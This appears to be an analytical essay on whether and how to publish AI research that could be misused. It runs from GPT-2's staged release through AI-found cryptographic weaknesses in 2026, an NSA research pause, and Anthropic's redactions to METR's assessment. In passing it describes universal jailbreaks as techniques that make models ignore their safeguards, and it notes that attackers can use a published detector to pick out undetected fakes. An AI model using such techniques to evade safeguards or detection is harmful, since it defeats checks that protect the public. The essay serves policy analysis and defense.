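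OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. If 100 of 10,000 articles were artificial and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, it would flag 95 artificial articles and 495 genuine ones, so more than four in five of the flagged articles would be genuine.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The finding offers some support to those who thought the danger was exaggerated. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model can't fully explain the lack of evidence, because anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model from August, and people found its text almost as credible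 as the full model's. But the three months between the two releases were a short time to detect fake text designed to look real.

OpenAI's reasons for the final release included the small gain in credibility and better detection research. Larger models from other groups were already available, but OpenAI had kept to its staged release to provide a complete test case. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark told the magazine that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

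### Attempts to analyse the disagreement

In early March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit organisations, held a dinner at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish fictional breakthroughs, such as a system that generates video or one that finds flaws in software. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that many participants thought misuse was easier to prevent while a project was being designed than after it was finished. A review panel would probably only delay a capability, because other laboratories would develop it too, so the panel's value depended on what defenders could do in the meantime.

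Twenty AI researchers answered a short survey afterwards. Some thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should do so under common standards. The sample was small and, as the organisers said, unscientific. Eckersley, one of the organisers, had also co-written the 2018 report.

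Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to identify the beliefs behind such differences. People disagree about the risks, including the risk that secrecy will concentrate power in a few wealthy groups, and about whether restricting a release would hinder misuse. They also disagree about future needs. If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to practise restraint on a fairly harmless one.

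This helps to explain why the two sides in the GPT-2 dispute often argued about different questions. Rao argued about the risk from one model and Anandkumar mainly about efficacy, while much of OpenAI's case concerned future needs. Nine months without known misuse could therefore support Rao's argument without refuting OpenAI's. Whittlestone and Ovadya also observed that researchers already choose what to publish, when and for whom, often for commercial or practical reasons, so restraint would not be entirely new. They did not try to decide when restraint was justified.

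### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, one of the 2018 report's authors, proposed a way to judge whether publishing a result would increase or reduce misuse. They left aside the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so a result may still be worth publishing even if their method finds that doing so would increase misuse.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's method, the assessor first asks whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other. If they probably would, publishing it helps them little. The assessor then asks whether attackers could use the knowledge, which depends on their skill and on how much the publication leaves for them to work out. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. This zone differs for each part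 of a release, since a trained model, for instance, mostly helps those who can't afford the training.

The assessor then asks whether defenders would have known about the threat without the publication, whether they could use the information, and how many more people would work on a solution because of it. An effective solution must also exist, and defenders must be able to implement it at a reasonable cost. Publication improves security if it helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

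Software flaws often pass this test. Other people are likely to find the same flaw, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Master-key systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear bomb.

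Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often be harder to defend against than flawed software, because many of its misuses exploit social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. A detector might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag genuine speakers. Attackers can also use a published detector to select the fakes it misses. When Grover's developers filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

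They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They called their analysis preliminary and did not estimate the fraction. Their examples were mostly about impersonation and fake text, which favours their conclusion. Publishing a program that finds software flaws might not make misuse worse, since vendors can patch the flaws it finds.

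They also ruled out a common argument for publishing, that another group will soon release the same thing. Researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is sensible advice for a community choosing its norms, because otherwise each laboratory could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is less helpful to a single laboratory whose competitors have not agreed to the norm. If a replica is about to appear anyway, withholding the original protects very few people and deprives honest researchers of it.

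## Which proposals were taken up, from 2020 to 2026

By late 2026 AI companies were using most of the practices discussed in the report, but it is much harder to say how much the report contributed to this. Red teaming and coordinated disclosure came from computer security and might well have reached AI developers anyway, and companies already sold access to hosted models in 2018. The clearest link is through two of the report's co-authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, in 2021. The report may have influenced their later choices, or they may have helped write it because they already held the views in it.

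### Weighing misuse before publication

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and consequences for society. The requirement applied more widely than anything in the report, which had suggested starting with areas of special concern. It also required less of authors, who had to discuss possible harms but did not have to withhold anything because of them. Allan Dafoe, one of the report's authors, and Jan Leike, who had attended the workshop, helped write a guide to these statements. Their involvement shows that people close to the report supported the requirement, but not that the report led to it.

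The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. In later versions, authors state whether they have discussed negative impacts and whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer no if they explain why. The question about safeguards comes close to pre-publication risk assessment, but authors assess their own work, after finishing it and possibly after putting it online.

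The Partnership on AI, which co-hosted the 2019 dinner on publication, tried to have possible harms assessed earlier. In 2021 it published voluntary recommendations that researchers disclose possible harms in their papers, that research managers consider those harms early in a project, and that conferences review risky papers separately.

### Central access and open models

OpenAI launched GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, commercially in June 2020 and offered it only as a hosted service. It explained that sales would pay for research, that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that a provider can respond to misuse by adjusting access, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model. Only the last reason concerns security, and the other two might have been enough to lead OpenAI to the same decision. Hosted access later became the usual way to offer the strongest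 models.

The main advantage of central access is that the provider can change the rules afterwards. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies were strengthening the safeguards on their models to stop anyone using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They could not have done this to copies on other people's computers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had asked how central access could remain viable once cheaper computing and more widespread expertise let more people run such systems themselves. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best hosted models by some months, so a restriction on hosted models may delay a determined attacker by only about that long.

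The value of such a delay depends on how much the models help attackers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. But only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed them, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. And laboratory work requires manual skill that a chatbot can't supply, while attacks on software and cryptography do not.

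### Red teaming and bounties

Developers now routinely red team their own models and describe the results in system cards, which are published with new models. They also test what damage a model could do to other people's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act on what they find. This testing is closer to the forecasting that the 2018 report called for than to a conventional red team exercise.

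Some companies now pay bounties for flaws specific to AI. Google extended its bounty programme to generative AI in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic offered money for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that reliably get a model to ignore its safeguards.

### An attack on HAWK

Anthropic's work on cryptography in 2026 is an example of these practices used together. HAWK was an experimental digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is authentic. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers had designed it to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review.

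HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that certain symmetries, ways of mapping the grid onto itself, would permit an attack if anyone could find them efficiently, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The expected number of operations needed to recover a key from the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and the scheme would have lost much of its appeal.

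The researcher supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. This is relevant to the 2018 report's prediction that AI would let people carry out attacks they lacked the skill for, although few criminals have a similar background or $100,000 to spend on one attempt.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published on 28 July. It released the full method and the attack code, and coordinated the announcement on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, which pointed out that they had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

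This was coordinated disclosure much as CERT/CC describes it, with the designers taking the place of a software vendor. The case was easy because nobody was relying on HAWK, so the flaw gave criminals nothing to attack, and withdrawing the scheme solved the problem. Anthropic acknowledged that a flaw in a system already in use would raise harder questions, which it thought academia, government and industry should answer together.

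In a second result, published the same day, the model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Finding the attack took about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Assessing a finding before publication depends on knowing whether it is correct, and human checking may not keep up if models produce many such findings.

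### The lattice results of November

On 16 November Anthropic sent a set of results on lattice cryptography to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Anthropic published the results two weeks later, and the panel published its assessment the same day.

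The most prominent result was an attack on structured lattices, which have a regular algebraic pattern that makes them efficient to use. Two of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on them. The attack requires a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack's running time as quasi-polynomial in *n*, the size of each structured component. In simplified form, the running time is 2 raised to the power *c*(log₂ *n*)², where *c* is a constant. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises that exponent from 64*c* to 81*c*, or by about 27%, whereas the exponent for an exponential-time attack would double. Making the components larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

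This did not endanger the two standards, which keep *n* at 256 and gain security by using more components. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions. It expected others to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would matter in practice. The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, and wanted NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic was slightly more cautious and said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, as Newsroom America reported.

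Of the approaches the 2018 report discussed, this case is closest to pre-publication risk assessment, combined with a short period of selective sharing. Outside experts could judge the danger before everyone received the details. They found little danger, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if they had asked it to withhold something.

CIRG also asked AI laboratories to report, along with their successes, what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Such reports would help standards bodies decide what to trust. Attackers could also use them to avoid wasting time on the systems that resisted, but that seems a minor drawback when those systems have held up.

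### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, *Feds* reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods.

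Here the disclosure analogy works better than it did for GPT-2, because cryptography has something like a patch. The newer standards use mathematics without these weaknesses, and users can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But switching is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

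Other organisations may take longer. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that well-coordinated organisations would adopt new defences quickly, while individuals, small companies and poorer states would depend on protection built into widely used technology. Google and Mozilla, which make web browsers, sped up their adoption of stronger encryption in response to the announcement, so many people will get some protection without doing anything.

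The secrecy has been only partly effective. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes how specialists tried to work out which systems were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the government's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken. If they are right, skilled attackers already know where to look, although they still have to find the method. Everyone else has little to go on, and Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems down. Naming the affected algorithms without describing the attack might have avoided some of this, but it would also have confirmed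 the target to attackers.

### The forecast of growing restrictions

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that developers and regulators would increasingly limit access to powerful AI, either because of reports like it or after a serious attack or scandal. The restrictions on cryptographic research fit that prediction, but they came about because the companies found the dangerous ability themselves and told the government.

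The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, then asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography, and they did, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for industry staff doing sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

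The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence had praised an earlier pause. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, promoted a moratorium on certain experiments. The scientists led that effort themselves, whereas the 2026 request came from the NSA, which has an interest in breaking codes. A right to see findings first could help the NSA warn defenders, but it could also let the agency exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

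Geo News reported that the clearance requirement, if imposed, would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s. The earlier rules left weak encryption in products for years. The new requirement would not do that, but it could slow the search for existing weaknesses. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to decide how such work was done, because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue".

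One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If so, a long pause could use up most of the American lead. The 2018 report recommended that policymakers hold back research only if the benefits justified it. A few months' delay while banks and browsers change their encryption might meet that standard. A permanent clearance requirement would be much harder to justify, because it would not bind foreign laboratories and would exclude many of the cryptographers who could help.

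### Redactions in the METR assessment

The 2018 report warned against citing the risk of misuse to justify commercial secrecy, and Anthropic's treatment of an outside assessment comes close to that practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

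According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a competitive reason, because a company that publishes a way to speed up AI research would lose an advantage. It can also be a safety reason, if faster progress is itself dangerous. The safety argument doesn't depend on malicious use, and the 2018 report had left races between developers outside its scope. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted, and Anthropic's researchers may not have needed to separate them.

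The arrangement met part of the 2018 request that anyone restricting openness explain why. METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

A related omission is harder to defend. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to the consultant Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. A franker statement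 of this uncertainty would have shown the public how close Anthropic was to its own warning threshold without giving rivals much help in speeding up their research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models it covered were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold.

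In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a tradeoff, though he would have preferred fewer. He suggested that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would be another form of selective sharing, since legislators could examine the evidence without the company giving it to its competitors.
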